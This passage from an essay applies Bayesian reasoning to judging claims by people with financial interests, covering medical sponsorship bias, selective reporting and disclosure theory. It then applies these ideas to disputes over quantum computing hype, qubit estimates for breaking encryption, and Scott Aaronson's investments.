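If we first took the advocate for an independent engineer and then learned of his interest, our belief should fall from 0.67 to 0.21. This large fall only returns our belief to roughly where it started, because his interest undercuts his testimony.

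Next, an outside laboratory tests the battery, using a test that a battery is 20 times as likely to pass if the claim is true. The battery passes. Together with the sales director's endorsement, this raises the probability to 0.84. Without his endorsement it would be 0.83, so it hardly matters whether we listen to him. (We can multiply the two ratios only if the test is independent of the director. If he picked out the best battery to send, passing means less.)

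These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, we could check how often the company endorsed past claims that later failed.

### When an endorsement should lower belief

Zenker (2012) explains in *Bayesian Argumentation* that evidence raises the probability of a claim only if the likelihood ratio is above 1. An endorsement lowers belief below the prior only if the ratio is below 1, meaning the advocate is more likely to endorse the claim if it is false than if it is true. If someone would endorse 50 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones, their endorsement lowers a claim's probability from 0.20 to about 0.14.

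Promotion can be evidence against a technology when people whose inventions work have a better option than promoting them. Suppose an inventor claims he can make hydrogen very cheaply. If his method works, he can borrow from a bank, build a plant and keep the method secret. If it doesn't, he can make money only by selling shares to the public. An advertisement for the shares is therefore evidence that the method doesn't work. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the used-car market relies on a similar idea, that owners are more eager to sell cars they know to be faulty.

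The inventor's decision to sell shares is a bad sign because someone with a working process would probably do something else. He would want money whether or not the process worked, so his greed doesn't count against it. For most young technologies, seeking investors is not a bad sign in this way. A company with a working fusion reactor would still need investors and customers, and would probably promote itself at least as loudly as a company without one.

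Weak praise can also lower belief, as *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) discusses. If we ask a founder how far an electric aircraft can fly and hear only that its seats are comfortable, we infer that the founder would have told us the range if it were impressive.

### Do people reason this way?

Psychologists have tested whether people respond to ad hominem arguments roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) models a listener who isn't sure whether a speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker's report depends on the truth, while an unreliable speaker is as likely to assert a claim as to deny it, whether or not it is true.

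Suppose the listener's prior is 0.50, and a reliable speaker is never wrong. If the listener is 99 percent sure that the speaker is reliable, the report raises belief to 0.995. If an attack on the speaker reduces this confidence to 50 percent, belief falls to 0.75. If the listener is certain that the speaker is unreliable, belief stays at the prior of 0.50.

A speaker's reliability also limits how far their report can raise belief, a result that Oaksford and Hahn take from Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source*. If there is a 60 percent chance that the speaker is reliable, belief can't rise above 80 percent, however strong the evidence they describe. An advocate we only half trust therefore can't overcome this limit by describing more impressive experiments that nobody else has seen.

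In the experiment, 32 psychology students each read 16 short dialogues. In one, a speaker thinks a woman is probably right to recommend a contractor, and another speaker replies that her father-in-law owns the company. When the first speaker started out confident, the students put that speaker's belief at 0.68 before the reply and thought it should be 0.51 afterwards. The second speaker had said to be "absolutely certain" that the recommendation was bad, but the students thought belief should fall much less than that. Across all the dialogues, average belief fell from 0.50 to 0.37.

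The model explained 96 percent of the variation in the average ratings, but there were only eight averages, and Oaksford and Hahn adjusted four priors by hand to fit them. They also never measured what students would have believed without the woman's recommendation, so we can't tell whether the attack only cancelled her recommendation or made some students think worse of the contractor than if she had said nothing.

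In 2012 Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen reported three experiments on the argument that something is bad because Hitler was in favour of it. They calculated how convinced participants should be from the probabilities the participants themselves stated, so there were no free parameters to adjust. People's judgements responded to the factors that matter in a Bayesian analysis. In principle this kind of argument can be sound. If Hitler had supported 60 percent of bad transport policies and 20 percent of good ones, his support would be evidence against a transport policy. A critic of a technology would need a similar record for its promoters to show that their support counts against it.

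Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, began by asking whether jurors can disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. One theory of argument predicts that they can, because it treats an attack that breaks the rules of discussion as a fallacy that should not change anyone's belief. Bhatia and Oaksford adapted an earlier experiment on how reasonable people find such attacks, but measured changes in belief instead. People were very sensitive to whether the attack was relevant to the truth of the conclusion. Bhatia and Oaksford think jurors probably cannot switch off this sensitivity, although they infer this from everyday arguments. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, also found in two experiments that people's ratings of appeals to experts were broadly consistent with a Bayesian model.

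People seem to reason in roughly the right way when they discount an interested speaker's claims. But they can still discount them too much or too little if they are wrong about how often interested people mislead.

### The measured effect of sponsorship in medicine

The best data come from medicine, where researchers can compare studies a manufacturer paid for with studies it didn't. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

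Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. For side effects, there was too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

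The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual quality checks. They were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, meaning that participants or researchers did not know who was receiving which treatment. The bias seems to enter in ways these checks miss. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

At least some of the difference may arise without bias, because companies may choose to test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) largely avoided this problem by using psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs with one another but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Differences in the trials' recorded characteristics did not explain this, but publication bias, researchers' tendency to publish favourable results more often,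 was important.

Suppose half of all drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises our belief that the drug works from 0.50 to 0.80. Sponsored trials give favourable results about 27 percent more often. Cochrane's figures don't show which drugs the extra favourable results belong to, but in the worst case they all belong to drugs that don't work. Sponsored trials would then give favourable results for 47 percent of those drugs, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.7, and a favourable sponsored trial would raise our belief from 0.50 to 0.63.

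Even then, the sponsor's trial is evidence that the drug works. It is much weaker evidence than an independent trial but much stronger than the sales director's endorsement, because a trial can fail to show a benefit.

These figures may not apply to young technologies. A drug company usually has to test a finished product on patients, against a comparison group, and show the results to a regulator. A company developing a fusion reactor may have no finished product, no agreed measure of success and no regulator checking whether the reactor will produce cheap electricity. Much of what the company says also consists of forecasts that nobody can test for years. Exaggeration could easily be worse under these conditions.

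The bias may even run the other way at an early stage. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found that those without industry money reported larger benefits, even when the comparison included only studies with blinded investigators. One possible reason is that a company loses money if a misleading animal result leads it to pay for large human trials of a drug that doesn't work, while a university researcher can publish an exciting animal result and move on. This is only one class of drugs, but it shows that we have to ask what each person gains from a particular error.

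### Selective reporting

An advocate can mislead people without saying anything false, by reporting only the good results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the records companies had to submit to the American regulator. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the real figure was 51 percent.

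Selective reporting can greatly reduce how much a result should raise belief. Suppose we start with a belief of 0.20 that a company's battery works, and that a working battery passes a certain test 80 percent of the time while a useless one passes 5 percent of the time. If the company ran the test once and the battery passed, the likelihood ratio is 16, and belief rises to 0.80. But if the company ran ten independent tests and told us only that the battery passed at least one, the ratio is about 2.5, because a working battery would almost certainly pass at least once and a useless one would do so about 40 percent of the time. Belief then rises only to 0.38.

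The company's statement is the same in both cases, and it is true, so we need to know how many tests the company ran to interpret it. This is why medical journals ask researchers to register a trial before it starts, and Oostrom's results suggest that registration may help overcome the bias. A technology company could similarly announce a demonstration in advance and let journalists watch, whatever happens.

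### When silence counts against a claim

Economists have studied what to conclude when someone who could prove a claim chooses not to. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and can hide facts about it, but can't lie about them. He found that if buyers are suitably sceptical, the seller reveals everything.

Suppose five companies sell batteries that last 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 charges. Each has a certificate to prove it, and buyers pay more for a longer life. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume the average of 3,000. The companies with the 4,000- and 5,000-charge batteries can get a higher price by showing theirs, so they do. Buyers then assume the remaining batteries average 2,000, so the company with the 3,000-charge battery shows its certificate too. The last two average 1,500, so the company with the 2,000-charge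 battery does the same. Only the company with the 1,000-charge battery gains nothing by showing its certificate, and buyers can infer its battery's life from the fact that it hasn't.

Suppose there is a cheap independent test of our battery, and a company would publish the results 70 percent of the time if its battery worked and 5 percent of the time if it didn't. If the company publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio is 30/95, or about 0.32, and by Bayes' rule our belief should fall from the prior of 0.20 to about 0.07. The sales director's interest could not by itself lower our belief this far below the prior.

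When an advocate has a financial interest in a technology, a lack of published good results is stronger evidence that there are none. A company trying to raise $100 million has a strong reason to publish a good result, while a retired engineer with no money at stake may not bother.

The argument needs several conditions, and new technologies often fail to meet them:

- The advocate has to possess the proof, and the audience has to know this. A company that hasn't run the test can't publish the result.
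- Outsiders have to be able to verify the proof.
- Publishing it has to be cheap. A test that costs $50 million, or gives away a trade secret, may not be worth it even to a company with an excellent product.
- The audience has to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion.

If secrecy matters so much that a company with a working battery would publish only 10 percent of the time, silence lowers our belief that the battery works from 0.20 to just 0.19. Audiences also can't be relied on to interpret silence correctly. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with bad news often kept it to themselves, and that the people they dealt with were not sceptical enough about the silence.

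Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between advocates can make up for an audience's naivety. If one side hides a fact, the other side has a reason to reveal it. This works only if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed and whoever gains from revealing a fact knows it and can prove it.

In 2018 the truck maker Nikola released a video of its electric truck moving along a road. In 2020 Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nikola's shares, published evidence that the truck had been rolling down a hill. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. Both companies had a financial interest in being believed, but Hindenburg's interest also gave it a reason to find out how the truck was moving.

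Investors can't easily bet against a private start-up, though, and a rival may be unable to see inside its laboratory. Rivals may also benefit from the same public belief. Two fusion companies will readily criticize each other's reactors, but neither gains by telling investors that fusion power is 40 years away.

### When every expert gains

Relying on experts is hardest in a field where they all gain if the public believes in it. A sceptic can say that it makes no difference how many of them agree.

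The sceptic is right that agreement can be very weak evidence. If three disinterested engineers independently endorse our battery, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, the combined ratio is 512 and belief rises from 0.20 to 0.99. But if two of them are repeating what the third told them, their endorsements add no evidence, and belief should rise only to 0.67.

A shared interest can have a similar effect even if the experts never talk to each other. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that money has corrupted the whole field, so that every expert endorses the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise, each expert judges independently and endorses 80 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises belief from 0.20 to 0.29. If ten out of ten experts endorse the claim, the ratio is only 1.1 and belief rises from 0.20 to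 0.22.

In this example, ten experts who all agree are less convincing than one whose colleagues we haven't heard from. Honest experts who each miss one true claim in five would rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests that the field is corrupt. This assumes that honest experts make mistakes independently. If they had all checked the same conclusive proof, we would expect them to agree.

The sceptic's argument still only returns us to what we believed before hearing the advocate. Experts in sound fields also gain from public belief, and we trust structural engineers, for example, because people outside the field can see that their buildings stay up.

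Experts who share an interest in their field's reputation may also be rivals within it. A fusion researcher who shows that another team mismeasured its plasma may win a prize and perhaps that team's funding. Agreement among experts is therefore better evidence that a particular measurement is right than that the field deserves more money. People in neighbouring fields can help judge whether it does, as they may know enough to assess the work without drawing on the field's budget.

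### Advice for people who aren't experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Interest is only one of the five kinds of evidence that Goldman says a novice can use to judge experts, and he recognised its limits. If most of a field shares the same bias, a novice can't correct for it by asking more people in that field. Goldman also warned against judging a claim by how many people believe it, because followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

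Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse can still look up on the predicted day and see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows no plasma physics can check whether a fusion company met the targets it announced five years ago. Track records work well for judging claims about timing, as long as the company has made enough dated promises. They are less useful for a technology that has never existed, because success at small steps doesn't guarantee success at the last one.

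### Statements against interest

Someone's interest can make their word more credible when they say something that the interest gives them a reason to hide, as with McCarthy's admissions about AI research. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but when the speaker is unavailable to testify, they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

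Suppose we give a probability of 0.20 to the claim that a company's batteries fail within a year, and then one of its engineers says publicly that they do. Suppose also that she would say this 30 percent of the time if it were true, because many people in her position would keep quiet, and 1 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 30, so our probability should rise to 0.88. We would learn very little if a rival company's salesman said the same thing.

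Before giving such a statement this much weight, we have to check that it is against the speaker's interest. The engineer might be about to join the rival company or have a grudge against her manager. A laboratory director who admits that a problem is far from solved may be asking for money to solve it. An employee who resigns from an AI company to warn about its products gives up a salary, but may gain attention or a new career. Even a sincere statement against the speaker's interest can be mistaken, because an honest pessimist may know no more about the future than an honest optimist.

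### Argument and authority

These methods are for judging a person's word, and we need them much less if we can examine the evidence ourselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives an example in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Suppose a famous geologist and a teenager with a criminal record each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, we should believe the geologist much more readily. But if both give the same argument and we understand every step, it should matter much less who is speaking.

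Yudkowsky argues that the truth of a claim affects what good arguments there are for it, and these arguments affect what experts believe. An expert's belief is useful because it means there is probably a good argument. If we already know the argument, the belief adds little. In probability terms, the argument "screens off" the authority from the truth.

When we can check the evidence for a claim ourselves, an advocate's greed gives us no further reason to doubt it. If a company publishes all its test data on a battery and we can analyse them, it doesn't matter that the sales director would have praised the battery anyway. Nor does it matter who paid for a proof that a computer has checked.

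Hearing an argument rarely makes its source completely irrelevant. Yudkowsky accepts that authority still counts for something after we have heard the argument, partly because an expert is more likely to know of evidence against it. Someone who reads a convincing ten-page case for a fusion reactor may not know that radiation makes the wall material brittle, but the designer does know and has a reason to leave it out.

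Many readers can't evaluate the technical argument themselves. If I can't follow the plasma physics, I can't judge from a 200-page technical paper whether its claims are correct. I have to trust its authors or whoever checked it, so it makes sense to ask who pays them. A physicist who can follow the paper has less reason to ask, so the two of us can reasonably give different weight to the same conflict of interest.

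## Quantum computing and the charge of greed

Quantum computing is hard for outsiders to judge because few of them can follow the physics, and many of the people who do understand it now have a stake in a quantum company. Venture capitalists invested a record $3.9 billion in the field in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A quantum algorithm acts on many qubits together so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right answers reinforce each other, which works only for certain kinds of problem. The main obstacle is errors, which occur when heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb the qubits. The best machines make a mistake in roughly one of every thousand operations on a pair of qubits, while breaking a common encryption scheme takes tens of millions of operations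 or more. Fault tolerance means computing reliably despite these errors. To achieve it, engineers spread the information in one logical qubit across many physical qubits, check the group repeatedly for signs of error, and correct what they find. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

### Gourianov's charge and Aaronson's reply

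In August 2022 the Oxford physicist Nikita Gourianov published "The Quantum Computing Bubble" in the *Financial Times*. The Next Web's *Oxford scientist says greedy physicists have overhyped quantum computing* (2022) quotes much of it. Gourianov wrote that scientists were increasingly tempted to oversell their results as money arrived in the 2010s, and that salespeople with no understanding of quantum physics then took senior jobs at quantum computing companies. He said some physicists privately saw no problem with taking "the easy money from the not-too-sophisticated investors" and earning private-sector salaries for academic research.

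Gourianov also made arguments that didn't depend on anyone's motives. Quantum companies earned very little, mostly from advising clients on how quantum computers might help them. Nobody had demonstrated a convincing way to overcome errors. People could also switch to encryption that a quantum computer can't break.

The Next Web's writer replied that IBM, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were all developing quantum computers. This is weak evidence that the technology will work, because companies of that size can afford to fund many projects that fail.

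Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has criticised quantum hype on his blog since 2007, had a better answer. In *That Financial Times QC skepticism piece*, he told Gourianov that there was "a great deal of truth" in the article, and agreed that investors and the press were hearing a misleading story. He treated the engineering as a separate question. In the 1990s, fault tolerance required operations 100,000 to a million times more accurate than anyone could perform. Experimenters had since improved accuracy about a thousandfold, and he found it easy to imagine them managing the rest.

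They might not have, since the first thousandfold improvement could have been the easiest. But we can check his argument against later measurements. In 2022 Aaronson put the accuracy of the best two-qubit operations on superconducting hardware at over 99.5 percent. In December 2025, his *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* reported that several kinds of hardware had passed 99.9 percent, which is around the threshold for fault tolerance. Nobody could have predicted or ruled out this improvement from what physicists were earning.

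### A limit that someone wanted left out

Gourianov didn't name the physicists he accused. Computational Complexity's *Quantum Stories* (2021) gives a more specific example, though also without names. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls a meeting on quantum computing sponsored by the National Science Foundation, where he suggested that researchers should explore the limits of quantum computers. A senior researcher said the report shouldn't mention this, because it might hurt the field's chances of funding.

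This is good evidence for the charge of greed, since the researcher gave money as the reason for leaving something out. But it is one man's memory of one remark, and Fortnow had a small interest in the suggestion because he studies the limits of computation. He also describes telling a congressional staffer who had worked on the National Quantum Initiative, a federal research programme, that the field was high risk and high reward. The staffer looked shocked, because nobody had told him the technology was speculative. Fortnow thinks most scientists working directly on quantum computing are honest about its problems, but that officials, university administrators and investors often don't hear about them. Some of the physicists interviewed in the United Arab Emirates also said they were more pessimistic in private.

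The researcher at the meeting wanted to hide limits on what quantum computers can do. If the report left out those limits, readers would have had less reason to trust its claims about the computers' uses, but no new reason to doubt that someone can build one.

### Does nature permit it?

The claim in principle is that physics allows large, reliable quantum computers. Theorists showed in 1995 and 1996 how error correction could work. Aaronson says their results rule out any fundamental obstacle, given known physics and weak assumptions about the errors.

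The best-known dissenter, the mathematician Gil Kalai, questions those assumptions. About twenty years ago he conjectured that errors in different qubits are correlated in ways that would seriously obstruct quantum computers. In *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing* (2026), he considers these conjectures still undecided.

Experiments have so far gone against Kalai. Google, Quantinuum and QuEra have machines with hundreds of qubits that can run thousands of operations, and Aaronson says they behave exactly as the theory predicts. But Craig Gidney, who works on quantum algorithms at Google, cautioned in a comment on Aaronson's December post that experiments could miss rare errors. In one Google experiment, the expected error rate was about one in a thousand per round of error correction, so an unexpected kind of error that struck once in a million rounds would have been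 very hard to notice. Gidney said he would declare victory over Kalai when logical operations failed only about once in a trillion times, and thought it more than 90 percent likely that at least one group would achieve this before 2030.

Gidney's employer gains if people believe in quantum computing, so his admission that the experiments could have missed something is more credible than a boast would be. The principle of quantum computing has strong support from people with and without a stake in the outcome. Gidney has also said in advance what would settle the question.

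### How many qubits it takes to break encryption

The most carefully studied engineering claim is that a large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, discovered in 1994, and break two common kinds of cryptography. RSA-2048 depends on how hard it is to factor a 2,048-bit number. 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, depends on a different problem and uses much shorter keys, so a smaller quantum computer could break it. Comparing an old estimate of the computer needed to break RSA with a new one for elliptic curves therefore exaggerates the progress.

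Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million in 2025. In February 2026, Paul Webster and colleagues proposed a design called Pinnacle that would need about 100,000. In March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu et al., 2026) described machines whose qubits are individual atoms held in place by laser light. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) proposed a machine built from superconducting "cat" qubits, whose design suppresses one of the two main types of error.

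Daniel Litinski's 2023 estimate implied that breaking 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography would take about 9 million physical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Google, lowered the estimate to less than half a million. The quantum-computing company IonQ has also published its own estimate.

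| Target | Design | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | about a week |
| RSA-2048 | Pinnacle, 2026 | 98,000 | about a month |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, faster version | 102,000 | 97 days |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, smaller versions | 11,000–14,000 | decades |
| RSA-2048 | Londe | 23,000 | 3 days |
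| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, faster version | 26,000 | 10 days |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, smaller version | 12,000 | 264 days |
| 256-bit curve | IonQ | 20,000 | under 26 days |
| 256-bit curve | Londe | up to 30,000 | 1 hour |

The smallest machines are generally slow. Cain and colleagues' smallest design for breaking elliptic-curve keys uses 9,739 atoms, and their formulas imply that it would take about two and a half years to break each key.

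Much of the recent fall in qubit estimates also comes from assuming different hardware. Both of Gidney's RSA estimates assume superconducting qubits that connect only to their neighbours, so the drop from 20 million to under a million reflects better algorithms and error correction. Most designs with about 100,000 qubits or fewer need connections between distant qubits, or qubits with unusual properties. Londe's estimate of 23,000 qubits rises to about 45,000 if the suppressed type of error strikes a qubit about once an hour instead of practically never. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), published two months after Cain and colleagues' paper, describes a design that also uses atoms but needs about forty times as many as their smaller versions.

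All of these are designs on paper. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that even Gidney's relatively cautious estimate assumes that every qubit on the chip works. Experimenters have run fault-tolerant operations on up to about 500 atoms. They have trapped more than 6,000, but have not computed anything with them. Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error checking takes a thousandth of a second, while a recent experiment on a smaller system took several times as long.

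That paper lists Oratomic, a California company trying to build such a machine, as an affiliation for all nine authors. Oratomic will find it easier to raise money if investors think 10,000 atoms are enough. This is a reason to look closely at the assumptions the authors had to choose, such as the thousandth of a second, but not to doubt the qubit counts that follow from them, because the paper describes the error-correcting codes in enough detail for rivals to check them.

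Rivals have an incentive to criticize each other's designs. Babbush and colleagues argue that a machine with half a million qubits and simple connections would probably be easier to build than a Pinnacle machine with under 100,000, which needs complicated wiring that nobody has demonstrated. Google, where Babbush works, builds chips with simple connections, so it has an interest in this argument too, but engineers can judge the wiring for themselves.

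### How Google proved it had a circuit without showing it

Google's researchers wanted people to believe their estimate for the elliptic curve, but they worried that attackers might use the circuit, the exact list of operations behind the estimate. They published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuit. Such a proof lets someone show that they have an object with certain properties without revealing it.

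The secret circuit adds two points on the elliptic curve, which is the most expensive step of the attack. An ordinary computer can simulate this step, so Google could test the circuit without a quantum computer. The proof works like this:

1. Google published a checking program. It takes a circuit as input and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the circuit.
2. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs. This stops Google from picking easy tests, because any change to the circuit also changes the tests.
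3. The program runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers, and confirms that the circuit stays within a stated number of qubits and operations.
4. Google ran the program inside software that produces a mathematical certificate. The certificate shows that the program ran correctly and that some circuit with that fingerprint passed. Anyone can verify it, and it doesn't reveal the circuit.

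If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Google couldn't realistically have found a bad circuit that passed by luck. An error rate of 1 percent is good enough, because the attack would then fail at most 1 percent of the time.

One version of the circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that need the most resources. The full attack repeats the addition 28 times, and each repetition needs about 200,000 more Toffoli gates to look up numbers in a table. The total is about 81 million, which is within the 90 million Google claimed.

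Someone who thinks Google will say anything to sell its technology can still verify the certificate, but they have to trust the checking program, and its first version had bugs. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited those bugs to forge a proof of a better circuit that it didn't have. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims.

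Gidney, a co-author, wrote that the team hadn't expected the secret to last the year, because elliptic-curve circuits use the same adders and multipliers as other circuits, so anyone who improves those can improve the attack. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a public circuit that does the same addition with 893 logical qubits and stays within Google's limit on Toffoli gates. We therefore no longer have to rely on Google's word, or even its certificate, to believe that such a circuit exists.

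The certificate covers only the logical circuit. The figure of half a million physical qubits also depends on error rates and chip layout, which we have to judge in the usual way. Babbush and colleagues also advise cryptocurrency owners on what to do, and their finances matter more for judging that advice. They declare that none of them was betting against a cryptocurrency when the paper first came out, and that some owned cryptocurrencies.

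### When it might arrive

Claims about timing have weaker support. In December 2025 Aaronson wrote that the year's results had made him take the plans of companies such as Google and Quantinuum for 2028 or 2029 more seriously. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026), he said he couldn't rule out a codebreaking machine within three or four years, but he did not claim to know the date.

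Sceptics who commented on that post complained that no quantum computer had reliably used Shor's algorithm to factor a number larger than 21. Aaronson compared their complaint to asking Manhattan Project physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He argued that quantum computers will not factor impressive numbers until error correction works, and that the numbers will grow quickly after that. He thinks people should instead ask how accurate the computers' operations are.

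The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves the public without a simple way to check progress. A layperson can see whether a machine has factored 35 but needs an expert to interpret an accuracy of 99.9 percent, and many of the experts work for the companies. A test of intermediate size would help. Londe suggests a 512-bit version of a related codebreaking problem, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

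Aaronson also thinks we should lean towards late dates when discussing useful applications and early dates when discussing codebreaking. This makes sense for planning, because someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can decrypt them. A hospital with records that must stay private for 30 years should therefore change its encryption even if it thinks such a machine is unlikely by 2030. This is good advice even when it comes from a security firm that will profit from it.

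### Weaker claims about optimisation and finance

Shor's algorithm is vastly faster than any known method for ordinary computers, but most of the business problems that quantum companies talk about have no comparable algorithm. In December 2025 Aaronson listed the main known applications as simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking encryption, and eventually "some modest benefits" for optimisation, machine learning and other areas. He said the list had hardly changed in 25 years. A commenter on his post objected that even in chemistry, companies mostly want fixed properties such as a molecule's lowest energy, and that a large quantum advantage is less certain for these than for simulating how a system changes over time.

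For optimisation, companies often have to rely on something like Grover's algorithm, which searches *N* possibilities in roughly the square root of *N* steps. Suppose a bank wants the best of a trillion possible portfolios. An ordinary chip that checks a billion a second needs 1,000 seconds. Grover's algorithm needs only about a million steps, but error correction makes each step slow. If the quantum computer runs 1,000 steps a second, it also takes 1,000 seconds. The bank could instead buy 100 ordinary chips and finish in 10 seconds. These speeds are invented, but Aaronson also argues that the problem must be enormous before Grover's algorithm makes up for the slowdown from error correction.

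The charge of hype is strongest here. Aaronson says some companies have concentrated on high valuations and on telling small investors and governments that quantum computers will soon transform optimisation, machine learning and finance. He quotes IonQ's chief executive as saying that quantum computers, unlike AI, won't hallucinate "because they're deterministic". In fact, the result of measuring a qubit is generally random. But IonQ also produced one of the estimates in the table, and we would need to find an error in that estimate to reject it.

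Aaronson sees almost no overlap between these companies and the ones trying to solve the real technical problems. He later suggested that this is partly because honest researchers find it unseemly to get rich before the machines are useful, so the dishonest ones collect most of the money. If he is right, an investor who hears mainly from companies that are good at raising money will get a worse impression of the field's honesty than someone who visits its laboratories.

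### The American awards for equity

In 2026 the US government announced awards for quantum computing work to nine companies, including IBM, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum, in exchange for shares in the companies. Whether the money is a rent, as a critic might call it, depends on the terms of the awards.

Suppose the government pays a company $100 million for shares that private investors would have bought for the same price. The company gets nothing it couldn't have got elsewhere, so there is no rent. If private investors would have paid only $70 million, the other $30 million is a subsidy. The subsidy is not a rent if the company needs it to do work that the government wants and investors won't pay for, such as building a shared test facility. But if the company would have done the same work for $70 million, the $30 million is rent, and whatever the company spent on lobbying to get it was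 rent-seeking.

When the government takes shares in return for an award, the rent is usually smaller than with a plain grant, because taxpayers get something back. But the award may also push up the share price if investors treat it as an official endorsement, which would give companies another reason to lobby. The government also gains a financial interest in the companies, so an official who praises one of them is speaking for a shareholder.

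To settle the matter, we would need to compare the price the government paid with what private investors were paying at the time, and find out what each company had promised to do. That information would not show whose machine works. The government chose both Quantinuum and D-Wave, although Aaronson thought Quantinuum's boasts about its results in 2025 were basically justified and has criticised D-Wave's claims for years.

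### Aaronson's own investments

For years, people on Twitter accused Aaronson of having a hidden stake in what he wrote, either through bets against D-Wave or IonQ or through shares in their competitors. He says he had no such stake, but that his accusers usually did. In December 2025 someone who had bet on IonQ's shares promised to post about him every day until his university fired him.

Aaronson later acquired a stake. In *Announcing BQP Partners* (2026), he said that he and his brother David would invest in new companies in quantum computing, AI and other fields. On the BQP Partners page, David Aaronson writes that they invested in Oratomic in July 2026, and invites others to join their future investments. Scott Aaronson had also joined StarkWare's scientific advisory board in February (StarkWare, 2026). StarkWare sells blockchain technology based on quantum-resistant cryptography, so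 it may gain if people worry about quantum computers.

His old arguments are as good as they were before he had investments. If Grover's algorithm is too slow to help a bank, it was also too slow when his accusers were wrong about his finances. Likewise, D-Wave's machines would not have been any better if he had secretly bet against the company in 2015.

His earlier opinions and forecasts need more care, because readers took some of them on trust. We can compare what he said before and after he had something to gain. In 2022, well before he joined StarkWare, he was telling people with long-lived secrets to use quantum-resistant encryption. In December 2025 he was taking company plans for 2028 and 2029 seriously, and the fund now says on its page that quantum computers may break much of the internet's encryption "as soon as 2029". His investments therefore don't explain these views, and the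 views more likely led to the investments.

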